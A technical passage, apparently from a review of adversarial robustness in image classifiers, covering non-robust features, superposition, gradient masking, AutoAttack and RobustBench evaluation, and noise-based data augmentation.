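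They then tested two predictions on 18 networks of varying robust accuracy from the RobustBench leaderboard. As predicted, networks with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional categories, and random images lay further from those categories. The most robust networks still had a participation ratio of about 250, far above that of natural images. In a few of their lowest-dimensional classes, with ratios between 80 and 140, searches that started from noise produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer. In ordinary networks, the resulting images still looked like noise.

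The correlation is clear, but nobody has shown that reducing this dimension produces robustness, because none of the networks had been trained to reduce it. Training on attacked images could lower the dimension and raise robust accuracy separately. One of the networks also fits the theory poorly. Its robust accuracy was 43.21%, yet its participation ratios ranged from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs, so a network can evidently gain considerable robustness while some of its categories still fill almost the whole space.

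The measurement method may also create part of the correlation. The search starts from uniform noise, which varies in all 3,072 directions. If a network is fragile, a tiny change turns the noise into a confident "cat", and the search stops almost where it began. The collected images are still nearly pure noise, so their measured dimension is close to the maximum. If a network is robust, the search has to change the noise more and give it more structure. The measured dimension therefore partly reflects how easily small changes move the network's output, which is what the dimension is meant to explain. The result for CLIP's meaningless caption fits this reading, since the dimension was as high as for a real caption.

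The comparison is also between photographs and images found by a search that starts far from any photograph. If the network's output is continuous, the set of inputs above a confidence threshold extends at least slightly in every direction, so the estimates describe how widely the sampled images spread, not the strict dimension of the set. A more direct test would be to train networks to shrink these categories without showing them attacked images, then measure whether their robust accuracy rises.

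## Predictive but fragile patterns in the training data

Tanay and Griffin argued that overfitting causes decision boundaries to tilt in directions where photographs barely vary. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed instead that the boundaries tilt because those directions contain faint patterns that help to classify new images, so a network that uses them is more accurate.

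### Useful features and robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an input into one number, such as a measure of how furry an animal looks. They scale each feature to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. With two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature's usefulness is its correlation with the label, the average of y·f(x). A feature is useful if this average is positive. Its robust usefulness is the same average under attack:

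the average, over the data, of the minimum of y·f(x + δ) over all permitted δ.

A feature is robustly useful if this second average is also positive. A useful feature is non-robust if an attacker can make the average negative, so that the feature points to the wrong class.

Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, shows that an attack on a linear feature subtracts a fixed penalty from the feature's usefulness. If the attack's ℓ2 norm is limited to ε, the penalty is ε/s, where s is the standard deviation of the data in the feature's direction. Features are therefore more fragile in directions where the data vary less.

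Suppose each input consists of two independent numbers. The first averages 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. The second averages 0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The attacker can move the input by 0.2. The first number has a usefulness of 0.71, which falls to 0.57 under attack. The second has a higher usefulness of 0.89, which falls to −0.89 under attack.

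If the numbers follow bell curves, the most accurate classifier gives the second number 40 times the weight of the first. It has a clean accuracy of 98.7% but a robust accuracy of 9%. A classifier that uses only the first number has a clean accuracy of 84.1% and a robust accuracy of 78.8%. Ordinary training favours the fragile classifier because the training loss does not account for attacks.

### Removing the fragile patterns

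Nobody can list all the features in a photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues used a robust network as a filter:

1. Train a network on worst-case perturbed CIFAR-10 images, with an ℓ2 limit of 0.5.
2. For each training image x, pick another training image at random, whatever its class.
3. Adjust the random image's pixels over 1,000 gradient steps, until the robust network's last internal layer responds to it much as it responds to x.
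4. Give the result the label of x.
5. Train a new network on these images in the ordinary way, and test it on normal images.

The new images should contain the patterns that the robust network uses to recognise x. Whatever remains of the random image is unrelated to the label.

| Training method and images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 limit 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
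| Ordinary training, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary training, images made with a robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary training, images made with an ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Training on worst-case inputs, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

Changing only the training images raised robust accuracy from 4.49% to 48.20% at the smaller limit, so the network's design and ordinary training do not by themselves make a network fragile. The procedure for making the images does not explain the gain, because it produced no robustness when the filter was an ordinary network. However, the network trained on the new images was much less robust than the robust network used to filter them, and the method still requires training a robust network first.

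### Learning from wrong labels

The other experiment tests whether fragile patterns are enough to classify normal images:

1. Train an ordinary classifier.
2. Choose a target class for each training image. In one version the target is random. In the other it is always the next class on the list, so every cat gets the target "deer".
3. Use PGD, with an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, to make the classifier give that answer.
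4. Label the altered image with the target class. To a person, the training set now contains pictures of cats with the label "deer".
5. Train a new network on these images, and test it on normal images with their correct labels.

On CIFAR-10, the new network scored 63.3% with random targets and 43.7% with next-class targets. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, it scored 87.9% and 64.4%.

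The next-class result is the more surprising one. A network that had learned what people see in those pictures would call every test cat a deer and score close to zero. The argument from the 43.7% runs as follows:

1. The perturbations are too small to overturn robust features, so a cat altered towards "deer" still has the robust features of a cat.
2. Learning from those features lowers the new network's score, because it ties the look of a cat to the label "deer".
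3. The new network still classifies normal images at more than four times the rate of chance.
4. A fixed rule sets the labels, so the perturbation is the only other part of an image that could connect it with deer.
5. The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that also occur in normal pictures of deer.

If the original classifier's weakness came only from overfitting, the perturbations would reflect quirks specific to that classifier and teach the new network nothing about real deer. The conclusion also suggests why adversarial examples transfer. Two networks trained on similar data are likely to learn the same fragile patterns, so an attack on one works on the other. In a comparison of only five network designs, Ilyas and colleagues found a positive correlation between how much a design learned from the relabelled images and how easily transferred attacks fooled it.

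### The Distill debate

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published a set of comments on this work, and Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) answered each in *Discussion and Author Responses*.

One worry was that the perturbations contained traces of robust features. Suppose a robust feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack can shift it by 0.1. If the new labels are random, the feature is at first unrelated to them, but the attack moves it 0.1 towards each new label, which creates a weak correlation in the correct direction. If every cat is instead relabelled "dog", the feature only falls from 1 to 0.9, so it still indicates a cat.

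In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) measured this effect with a linear classifier that could use only ten robust features. The classifier scored 23.5% on normal CIFAR-10 images after training on the random-target set, but 6.81%, below chance, after training on the next-class set. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had built the next-class set to rule out such leakage. The 63.3% accuracy from the random-target set is therefore partly due to robust features, but leakage does not explain the 43.7% from the next-class set.

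Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, questioned whether the perturbations mattered. Wallace trained a network briefly, to 63.1% test accuracy, used it to label the training images, and kept only the 18,768 images it mislabelled. A new network trained on these unaltered images with the wrong labels scored 49.7% on the normal test set. Wallace's explanation is distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another from its outputs.

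In a smaller demonstration, Wallace trained a network to fit random labels on 32 points, then trained a second network only on adversarial examples for the first. The second network classified 23 of the 32 original points correctly, although random labels contain no pattern.

Engstrom and colleagues agreed that one network passes its features to the next, but argued that this could not produce accuracy on new images unless the features were useful. The 32-point demonstration does not contradict them, because it tests the second network on the same points that the first had memorised. Wallace's labels also came from the first network's output, which depended on visible content, such as a green background that led it to output "frog". The next-class experiment instead assigned labels by a fixed rule, so information about real deer could enter only through the perturbation.

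Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples that contain no useful patterns. The attack has to fool one network, f, into choosing the target class t while ten other networks, f₁ to f₁₀, keep choosing the correct class y. It does this by minimising

L(f, x, t) + the average of L(fᵢ, x, y) over the ten other networks.

Nakkiran then repeated the next-class experiment on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255:

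| Attack | Fools the attacked network | Transfers to a new network | Relabelled training: correct class | Relabelled training: next class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

The last two columns show how often the newly trained network assigned normal test images to their correct class or to the next class on the list. After training on Nakkiran's examples, it mostly chose the next class, calling cats "deer", as if the perturbations were not there. So perturbations within the same size limit can exploit both real patterns that a single network has learned and mere errors in that network.

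The PGD row also qualifies the original result. Engstrom and colleagues say that their networks learned more from the fragile patterns than from the visible content, but the reverse was true under Nakkiran's ℓ∞ limit, with 40.4% for the visible content and 23.7% for the fragile patterns.

Nakkiran also showed that overfitting alone can make a network fragile, using a task with no fragile patterns. Each image is entirely black or entirely white, apart from slight pixel noise, and a tenth of the labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier can withstand changes of 0.9 to every pixel, on a scale from −1 for black to 1 for white. When a ResNet18 was trained until it fitted almost every label, including the wrong ones, its predictions changed on nearly all test images after a change of 0.01. The same network was still robust after a single pass through the data.

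Engstrom and colleagues accepted these results. Their claim was that many adversarial examples, though not all, exploit useful patterns, so repairing a network's errors will not be enough to make it robust. They added that adversarial examples that do not transfer between networks are also not useful for training a new one, as their account of transfer predicts. Nakkiran's results also imply that a network that ignored every fragile pattern might still have errors an attacker could exploit.

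The definition has a weakness that nobody in the debate resolved. Goh showed that mixing a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one produces a feature that counts as useful and non-robust, even though the mixture contains no fragile pattern that predicts anything. Engstrom and colleagues agreed, but noted that such mixtures can't explain the next-class result, because the attack would flip only the useless part and the new network would learn to connect the useful part with the wrong label.

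### More features than dimensions

An alternative account starts from how networks represent information internally. Researchers who study this often use "feature" for a property of the input, such as "contains a dog's snout", that a layer represents as a direction in the space of its units' outputs. A layer with 20 units can have at most 20 directions at right angles to one another. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks can store more features than a layer has units by letting the directions overlap, which is called superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds the condition that some decoder must be able to recover each feature's value.

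Overlap causes interference. If feature i has the value aᵢ and the direction vᵢ, of length 1, then reading the layer along vⱼ gives

aⱼ + the sum of aᵢ(vᵢ·vⱼ) over all other features i.

Most features are zero on ordinary inputs, so the sum is small and a ReLU unit can filter it out. An attacker can change many features at once, choosing the sign of each change so that the effects add up.

Suppose 100 features share 20 dimensions and every pair overlaps by 0.2, either positively or negatively. If the attacker can change each feature by at most ε, the reading of one target feature moves by up to ε(1 + 99 × 0.2), or about 21ε, compared with ε if there were no overlap. Under an ℓ2 limit, overlap increases the maximum effect only about 2.2 times. The calculation is the same as for the linear classifier, with overlaps in place of weights. It assumes that the attacker can adjust the features directly,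 whereas an attacker on an image network can change only pixels.

Elhage and colleagues tested the idea on networks that compress a list of features through a narrow layer and try to reconstruct it. Making the features rarer made the networks store more of them per dimension, and vulnerability to an ℓ2 attack more than tripled. Elhage and colleagues were reluctant to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice.

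### Evidence for and against superposition

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, made a stronger case, with three experiments and a theoretical argument that superposition would account for many known facts together. On this account, perturbations look like noise because they alter many unrelated features that overlap with the target. Robust networks are easier to interpret because their features overlap less, and they lose clean accuracy because they can store fewer features.

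In their first experiment, Gorton and Lewis trained 30 toy networks with 100 features and 20 internal units, and varied how rare the features were. Rarer features led to more superposition and greater vulnerability, apart from a dip where the features formed opposite pairs. The experiment manipulates superposition, a possible cause of fragility, but does so indirectly, since making features rarer also changes the inputs used in the attack.

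In the other two experiments, Gorton and Lewis tested the opposite direction by using adversarial training, which trains a network on worst-case inputs, and then looking for a change in superposition. In toy networks, adversarial training reduced superposition, as measured by the number of features per dimension, and the average overlap in a non-robust network was about twice that in a robust one. These results don't establish that the reduction makes the networks robust, and some were more robust than their level of superposition would predict.

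For real images, Gorton and Lewis compared ResNet18 networks trained on ImageNet to resist attacks of different strengths. Nobody knows the true features of such a network, so they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns a large set of directions and rebuilds a layer's outputs from a few of them at a time. The autoencoders made smaller errors on the more robust networks, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. They could think of no other explanation, but the errors may be smaller because robust networks discard fine detail and so leave less to rebuild.

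Autoencoder scores need careful interpretation. Shi and colleagues report that, on several common tests, autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting values score almost as well as fully trained ones.

In ResNet18's last stage, PGD examples also activated 2.8 times as many autoencoder directions as normal images. This fits the theory, but it is only a correlation, and single-step FGSM examples hardly raised the number there.

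In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) found that adversarial training does not always reduce superposition. They measured a network's effective number of features by how evenly it uses its autoencoder's directions. In two-class tasks on small greyscale images, adversarial training increased this number, at most doubling it. In ten-class tasks, it reduced the number by up to 60%. Wider networks tended to gain features and narrower ones to lose them. In a full-width ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, early layers lost features and later layers gained many.

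This appears to contradict Gorton and Lewis's ResNet18 result, but the two teams used different measures and images. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and Bereska and colleagues find that harder tasks push networks towards fewer features. Even so, a network that becomes robust while storing more features per unit is hard to reconcile with superposition as the main cause of fragility.

The most direct tests change the amount of overlap between features. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, built an artificial task in which each input number counts as evidence for one class, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. When a network had fewer internal dimensions than classes, PGD found perturbations that matched those predicted from the overlaps, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. When it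 had one dimension per class, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. Attacks transferred between networks 5% of the time when the inputs were uncorrelated, and 98% of the time when correlations in the data forced the networks into the same arrangement of features.

Stevinson and colleagues then narrowed the last internal layer of vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10. When the layer had two dimensions for the ten classes, the overlaps between classes were a good predictor of which other classes a perturbation would affect (correlation 0.89). With ten dimensions, the correlation was only 0.16. These results are about which classes an attack affects, not how often attacks succeed, and they cover only the final layer. They conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but that networks can be vulnerable without it.

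### One mechanism or two?

Elimadi (2026) connects the two accounts in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, arguing that adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to store and therefore less superposition. Elimadi used the same kind of toy network, with 30 strong features that ranged up to 6 and 70 weak ones that ranged up to 0.2. Adversarial training removed exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of rarity tested, while ordinary training removed none at two of those levels.

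However, this outcome was close to guaranteed, because the attacker could move an input by 10% of its average length. In this set-up that is about 1, or five times the largest value of a weak feature, and a network cannot reliably reconstruct a feature that an attacker can overwrite completely. The task also has no class labels, so "non-robust" here means only "weak", not "predictive but fragile" as Ilyas and colleagues define it. In this chain, the fall in superposition is also a side effect of the network becoming robust, not the cause.

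Each mechanism can also occur without the other. The classifier with two input numbers fell from 98.7% to 9% accuracy, but it had only two features in two dimensions, so superposition played no part. In the artificial task of Stevinson and colleagues, every input number was valid evidence for its class, and the networks were fragile only because they had too few dimensions.

The two could still work together in image networks, and Gorton and Lewis use superposition to explain the relabelling experiment. They propose that the perturbations contain mixtures of useful features that interfere with the target class. This would help a new network recognise normal deer only if the interfering features also appear in real pictures of deer. The evidence for that is divided. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, features that occur together tend to be at right angles, so they do not interfere.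 In the vision transformers of Stevinson and colleagues, however, similar classes such as cats and dogs overlap.

The evidence that fragile patterns in the data cause adversarial vulnerability is currently stronger than the evidence for superposition, because Ilyas and colleagues changed only the training images and obtained a much more robust ResNet-50. Gorton and Lewis had no way to change only the superposition in such a network, so how much it contributes to the vulnerability is unknown.

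## How robustness is tested, and how tests have misled

Claims that a remedy makes networks less fragile depend on measurements of robust accuracy, and many published measurements have been far too high. An attack gives only an upper estimate of robust accuracy, because a failed attack doesn't show whether the image is safe or the attack was too weak. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench* that computing the true figure is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so no efficient general method is likely to exist.

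Certified accuracy can instead underestimate robust accuracy, because it counts only images with a proof of safety, called a certificate, and the proof may fail for an image that is in fact safe. RobustBench lists one CIFAR-10 network with an accuracy of 32.64% under AutoAttack and a certified accuracy of 32.24%, so its robust accuracy is known to within 0.4 percentage points. However, its clean accuracy is only 44.73%. When a network was not trained for certification, usually far fewer images can be certified than withstand attack, so most published robustness figures depend on the strength of the attack.

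### Gradient masking

Suppose a classifier has a single input, a brightness of 100, and an attacker may change it by up to 8 steps. The loss is 0.1 from 92 to 106, climbs to 3.0 between 106 and 107, and stays there up to 108. The classifier is wrong at 107 and 108. The loss is flat around 100, so its gradient there is zero and FGSM has no direction to follow. PGD with a random start finds the error only if it starts above 106, a one-in-eight chance. Checking all 17 whole-number values would find the error, but a CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 input values and therefore 17³⁰⁷² combinations, too many to check.

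A small gradient can mislead an attack more than a zero gradient. If the loss falls by a thousandth with each step of brightness between 92 and 106, the gradient at 100 is tiny and negative. FGSM uses only the gradient's sign, so it moves to 92, away from the error.

This fault, in which a model resists gradient-based attacks while adversarial examples remain nearby, is called gradient masking. It can arise by accident. Multiplying all of a model's scores by 1,000 changes no labels, but for the picture of a cat that scored 5.1 for "cat" and 4.7 for "dog", it raises the margin from 0.4 to 400. The computer then rounds the probability of "cat" to exactly 1, which makes the gradient of the cross-entropy loss exactly zero. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a published CIFAR-10 network with this problem.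 PGD was almost useless against it until they divided its scores by a constant.

### Defences that failed

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on gradient masking. New attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. The other two were forms of adversarial training, and the attacks did not reduce their claimed robustness.

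The new attacks dealt with three causes of masking:

- Some defences contained a step that gradients could not pass through, such as rounding. The attackers ran the defence unchanged to get its output, but substituted a similar smooth function when they computed the gradient. They called this backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA.
- Some defences altered the image or the network at random, so the gradient from a single run was unreliable. The attackers averaged the gradient over many runs.
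- Some defences put the image through a long optimisation process before classifying it, which made gradients vanish or explode. The attackers rewrote the problem in terms of other variables, or used BPDA.

One of the seven, thermometer encoding, replaced each colour value with a row of ones and zeros. Combined with adversarial training, it reportedly kept 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a limit of about 8/255. BPDA reduced that to 30%, while the network of Mądry and colleagues, which didn't use the encoding, kept 47%. The encoding had made adversarial training less effective because the attack used to generate the training examples was too weak.

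Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of masking, though they caution that these may not cover every case:

- A single-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one.
- An attack without access to the gradient succeeds more often than one with it.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where a gradient-based attack finds none.
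- Raising the limit does not raise the success rate.

They also recommended adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs after the defence is complete, using full knowledge of how it works. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report that the share of new defences with an adaptive evaluation rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Yet their own attacks substantially reduced the accuracy of all 13 recent defences they tested.

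Tramèr and colleagues' attacks were simpler than those in the original evaluations and needed no new techniques. The original attacks had often optimised for the wrong goal. One defence, for example, added noise to an image and rejected it if the classifier's scores changed suspiciously. It detected images made with PGD because the classifier's errors on them were abnormally confident. Tramèr and colleagues instead adjusted each image until its scores matched those of an ordinary image from another class, even under noise. The classifier then got every attacked image wrong, and the detector rejected none of them.

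Another of the 13, k-Winners-Take-All, masked gradients on purpose. It keeps only the k largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which outputs survive, so the loss consists of flat stretches separated by sudden jumps, much like the one-dimensional example. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image, which smoothed out the jumps. Their attack reduced accuracy from the reported 13.1% to 0% for an ordinarily trained ResNet-18, and from 50.0% to 0.16% for an adversarially trained one.

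No single attack would have defeated all 13 defences, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. Finding an effective attack depends on the tester's skill and effort, so published robustness figures are hard to compare.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein took the opposite approach and built a test that needs no adjustment by the user. AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that the previous ones failed to break:

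1. **APGD with cross-entropy** is a version of PGD that sets its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε. At fixed checkpoints it halves the step if fewer than three quarters of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving, and then continues from the best point so far.
2. **APGD with the difference of logits ratio** uses a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores. In its basic form, this is minus the margin divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. If the cat picture's third score is 1.1, the loss is −0.4/4.0, or −0.1, and multiplying every score by 1,000 leaves it unchanged. AutoAttack uses a variant that aims at up to nine wrong classes in turn.
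3. **FAB** looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, instead of the highest loss within the limit.
4. **Square Attack** makes random changes and keeps those that help. It sees only the network's scores, so masked gradients do not affect it directly.

Croce and Hein's results for three CIFAR-10 networks, at limits of about 8/255, show why a combination is safer than any single attack:

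| Accuracy under | Mądry and colleagues' network | Network with oversized scores | k-Winners-Take-All |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 87.14% | 81.30% | 79.28% |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 44.75% | 79.67% | 39.99% |
| APGD, logits ratio | 44.28% | 41.16% | 32.34% |
| FAB | 44.75% | 40.73% | 79.28% |
| Square Attack | 53.10% | 47.99% | 20.44% |
| All four combined | 44.04% | 40.22% | 18.50% |

The FAB attack failed on every image for the k-Winners-Take-All defence, but Square Attack still showed that the defence was weak. In all, Croce and Hein tested 49 networks without random components. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported for 48 of them, by more than 10 points in 13 cases and more than 30 points in eight. For the remaining network, it came within 0.03 points of an evaluation that had used 180 restarts.

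These results made AutoAttack attractive as a common test because it was usually stronger than the attacks defenders had chosen for themselves, took about as much computation to run, and was the same for everyone. It became the norm through its use in RobustBench, which *VanillaBench* (2026) calls the most widely used standardised benchmark in the field. Croce and Hein presented it as a minimum requirement, not as the strongest possible attack.

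### How RobustBench corrects its figures

Croce and colleagues restrict the leaderboard to networks that AutoAttack can test fairly. An entry must have gradients that are generally not zero, give the same output each time for the same image, and classify without an optimisation loop. They also invite outside researchers to attack the entries. If another attack finds a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack did, they list it in a separate column as the "best known" figure, which is still an upper estimate. For most leading entries, the two figures are identical or differ by a few hundredths of a percentage point.

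The k-Winners-Take-All entry is one of the exceptions. Its original paper reported 52.4% accuracy under attack, and AutoAttack reduced that to 18.50%. Square Attack had lowered the accuracy by more than 10 points after the gradient-based attacks had finished, which is a warning sign of masking. Croce and colleagues therefore ran Square Attack 30 times instead of once, and accuracy fell to 7.40%. They also added a warning to AutoAttack that appears whenever Square Attack lowers the result by more than 0.2 points.

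That warning did not reveal the problem with MeanSparse, a component added to a robust network after training to suppress small variations in the network's internal values around their average. Adding it to the leaderboard's top network raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%, an apparent record. APGD combined with BPDA, which gets around the suppression when computing the gradient, reduced accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below the unmodified network's 73.71%.

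Two other MeanSparse entries show the same pattern. One fell from 72.08% to 68.94%, below its base network's 71.07%. The other, on RobustBench's list for CIFAR-100, a similar set of images with 100 classes, fell from 44.78% to 42.25%, below its base network's 42.66%. All these figures are upper estimates, so they do not prove that MeanSparse does harm, but they give no evidence that it helps.

The warning probably failed to trigger in these cases because Square Attack is much weaker than gradient-based attacks on most robust networks. On the network of Mądry and colleagues, it trailed them by about nine points. Masking can therefore weaken those attacks by two or three points, and they will still outperform Square Attack. A gain of that size from an unusual component should be tested with an adaptive attack before anyone believes it.

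### Measuring at every limit

AutoAttack tests robustness at one limit on perturbation size at a time. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) instead combines attacks that, like FAB, look for the smallest harmful perturbation of each image. If the smallest perturbations found for four images are 2, 5, 9 and 12 brightness steps, robust accuracy is 50% at a limit of 8 and 25% at a limit of 10. One set of runs therefore gives an estimate of robust accuracy at every limit.

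They built the combination using 17 robust networks, repeatedly adding whichever attack improved it most for the computation it required, and then tested it on 13 others. At the standard ℓ2 limits, their largest combination matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13, by 1.5 points on average. For one ImageNet network, it lowered the estimated robust accuracy from 20.3% to 15.5%. At the standard ℓ∞ limits, it matched or beat AutoAttack on only five of the 13 and was 0.2 points weaker on average. The usual ℓ∞ figures therefore seem close to the lowest that current gradient-based attacks can reach, while some ℓ2 figures are clearly too high.

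Rankings also changed with the limit on perturbation size: across the range of ℓ2 limits tested, 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places. Some of these moves may mean little, since networks are hard to rank at limits where nearly all of them fail. The choice of norm made a clearer difference. The CIFAR-10 network that ranked first for ℓ∞ perturbations ranked 16th for ℓ2.

All the attacks in the combination follow gradients, so it cannot fairly test defences that mask gradients, as Scionis and colleagues acknowledge. It can refine the figures for ordinary adversarially trained networks, but it would be a poor replacement for Square Attack or for an adaptive attack on a defence such as k-Winners-Take-All.

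### Planting weak points during training

An average over test images can also hide a few very weak points. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, planted such points to see how easily an attack could exploit them. They borrowed the method from privacy research, where a "canary" is a training example planted to reveal a model's worst behaviour:

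1. Use an ordinary reference network to pick the 1% of training images that seem easiest to push across a decision boundary.
2. Leave each picture unchanged, but replace its label with the wrong class that the reference network scores highest.
3. Train a new network with the defence, and keep the canaries for which it has learned the wrong label.
4. Use PGD, with a limit of 8/255, to try to restore the original label.

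They tested three kinds of adversarial training on CIFAR-10: the standard method of Mądry and colleagues, and two variants called MART and TRADES.

| Training method | Robust accuracy | Attack success on ordinary images | Canaries learned | Learned canaries restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 51.31% | 36.82% | 67.40% | 91.10% |
| MART | 52.72% | 35.49% | 80.60% | 88.59% |
| TRADES | 49.79% | 38.65% | 98.00% | 64.29% |

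The attack worked far more often on canaries than on ordinary images, and the three methods differed much more in this respect than in robust accuracy. But when a canary is a picture of a cat labelled "dog", the attack pushes the network back towards what the picture shows, which does not happen with a typical image. Under TRADES, the attack restored 52.27% of canaries even when Jung and Szyller chose both the images and the wrong labels at random, compared with a success rate of 38.78% on ordinary images. The results therefore do not show that the usual robust accuracies are too high. The comparison between methods is also uneven, because TRADES learned nearly all its canaries, while standard adversarial training learned only two thirds.

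Jung and Szyller ran the same audit on two certified defences, and no attack succeeded within a certified distance. But the certificates were much weaker for canaries. With randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote, the average certified ℓ2 distance was 0.449 for ordinary images and 0.061 for canaries.

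## Training on randomly altered inputs

Some remedies change the training data. The simplest, data augmentation, alters each training image at random and keeps its label, so the network trains on many versions of every image. Most engineers already use some data augmentation because it improves accuracy on new, unaltered images.

*Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (Siedel, Regmi and colleagues, 2025) describes many of the standard methods. Some change one picture at a time by flipping it, cropping it, shifting its colours or blanking out a patch. Gaussian noise adds an independent random number, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, to every colour value. Mixup blends two pictures and their labels, so a blend of 70% cat and 30% dog has the label "0.7 cat, 0.3 dog". CutMix pastes a rectangle from one picture into another and mixes the labels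 in proportion to the area each picture covers. AugMix applies a different random series of changes to each of several copies of a picture, then blends the results.

All these methods minimise an average. If T is a random change, the training algorithm lowers

the average of L(θ, T(x), y) over the training data and over T,

where mixup and CutMix change y as well. Robust accuracy depends instead on the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all permitted δ. Suppose that a network has a loss of 10 on one in a billion noisy versions of a picture and almost no loss on the rest. The bad version adds only 0.00000001 to the average, so training gains almost nothing by correcting it, but an attacker needs only that one.

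### Noise as a penalty on the gradient

Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, worked out how small random noise changes the cost function. Let ξ be the noise, and expand the loss around the original picture to second order:

L(x + ξ) ≈ L(x) + Σᵢ ξᵢgᵢ + ½ Σᵢⱼ ξᵢξⱼHᵢⱼ.

Here gᵢ is an entry of the input gradient and Hᵢⱼ is a second derivative of the loss. If each ξᵢ has a mean of zero, the first-order sum averages to zero. If the entries are uncorrelated and have variance σ², the product ξᵢξⱼ averages to σ² when i = j and to zero otherwise. This leaves

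average loss ≈ L(x) + (σ²/2)(H₁₁ + H₂₂ + … + Hₙₙ).

Now take the squared error, L = ½ Σₖ (sₖ − tₖ)², where sₖ is the network's k-th output and tₖ is its target. Differentiating twice gives

Hᵢᵢ = Σₖ [ (∂sₖ/∂xᵢ)² + (sₖ − tₖ) ∂²sₖ/∂xᵢ² ].

The curvature term at the end can be negative, which would make it a poor penalty, but Bishop shows that it drops out at the minimum. The network with the lowest squared error outputs the average target for each input, so sₖ − tₖ averages to zero over the labels that the input can have. Noise moves this optimum only by an amount of order σ². The curvature term already carries a factor of σ², so its contribution is of order σ⁴. (Bishop's printed formula halves this term, which makes no difference to the result.) What remains is

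average loss ≈ L(x) + (σ²/2) Σₖ ‖∇ₓsₖ‖₂².

Training with small noise is therefore roughly the same as training on the original pictures with a penalty on the squared length of each output's gradient. This depends on several assumptions:

- **The noise is small.** Researchers often use a σ of 0.1 or more, which moves a CIFAR-10 picture by a Euclidean distance of about 5.5. A second-order expansion may be poor over such a distance.
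- **The noise has zero mean, equal variance and no correlation between input values.** Crops, blur and colour shifts change neighbouring values together, so they penalise other combinations of slopes.
- **The network can represent the average target, and training finds it.** Away from that minimum, the curvature term remains.
- **The outputs are smooth.** A ReLU network has corners, where second derivatives do not exist.

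Classifiers usually train with cross-entropy. For this loss and outputs sₖ between 0 and 1, Bishop obtains a similar penalty in which each squared slope is divided by sₖ(1 − sₖ). If a logistic function turns a raw score into the output s, the penalty term equals s(1 − s) times the squared slope of the score. The factor s(1 − s) is 0.25 when the output is 0.5, but only about 0.01 when it is 0.99. Small noise therefore does little to flatten the scores of a network that is already confident.

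Even where every assumption holds, the penalty is too weak to stop an attack. If the score of the earlier linear classifier, with 3,072 weights of ±0.02, exactly matches the target, noise with σ = 8/255 raises the average squared-error loss by ½ × (8/255)² × 3,072 × 0.02², or 0.0006. The worst perturbation with an ℓ∞ size of 8/255 shifts the score by 1.93 and raises the loss by 1.86, which is 3,072 times as much. For noise to raise the average loss by that amount, σ would have to be 1.74 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, and the picture would be unrecognisable. If the score does not match the target, the gap is wider, because the attack also raises the loss through the first-order term, which averages to zero under noise.

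### Errors in noise and the nearest error

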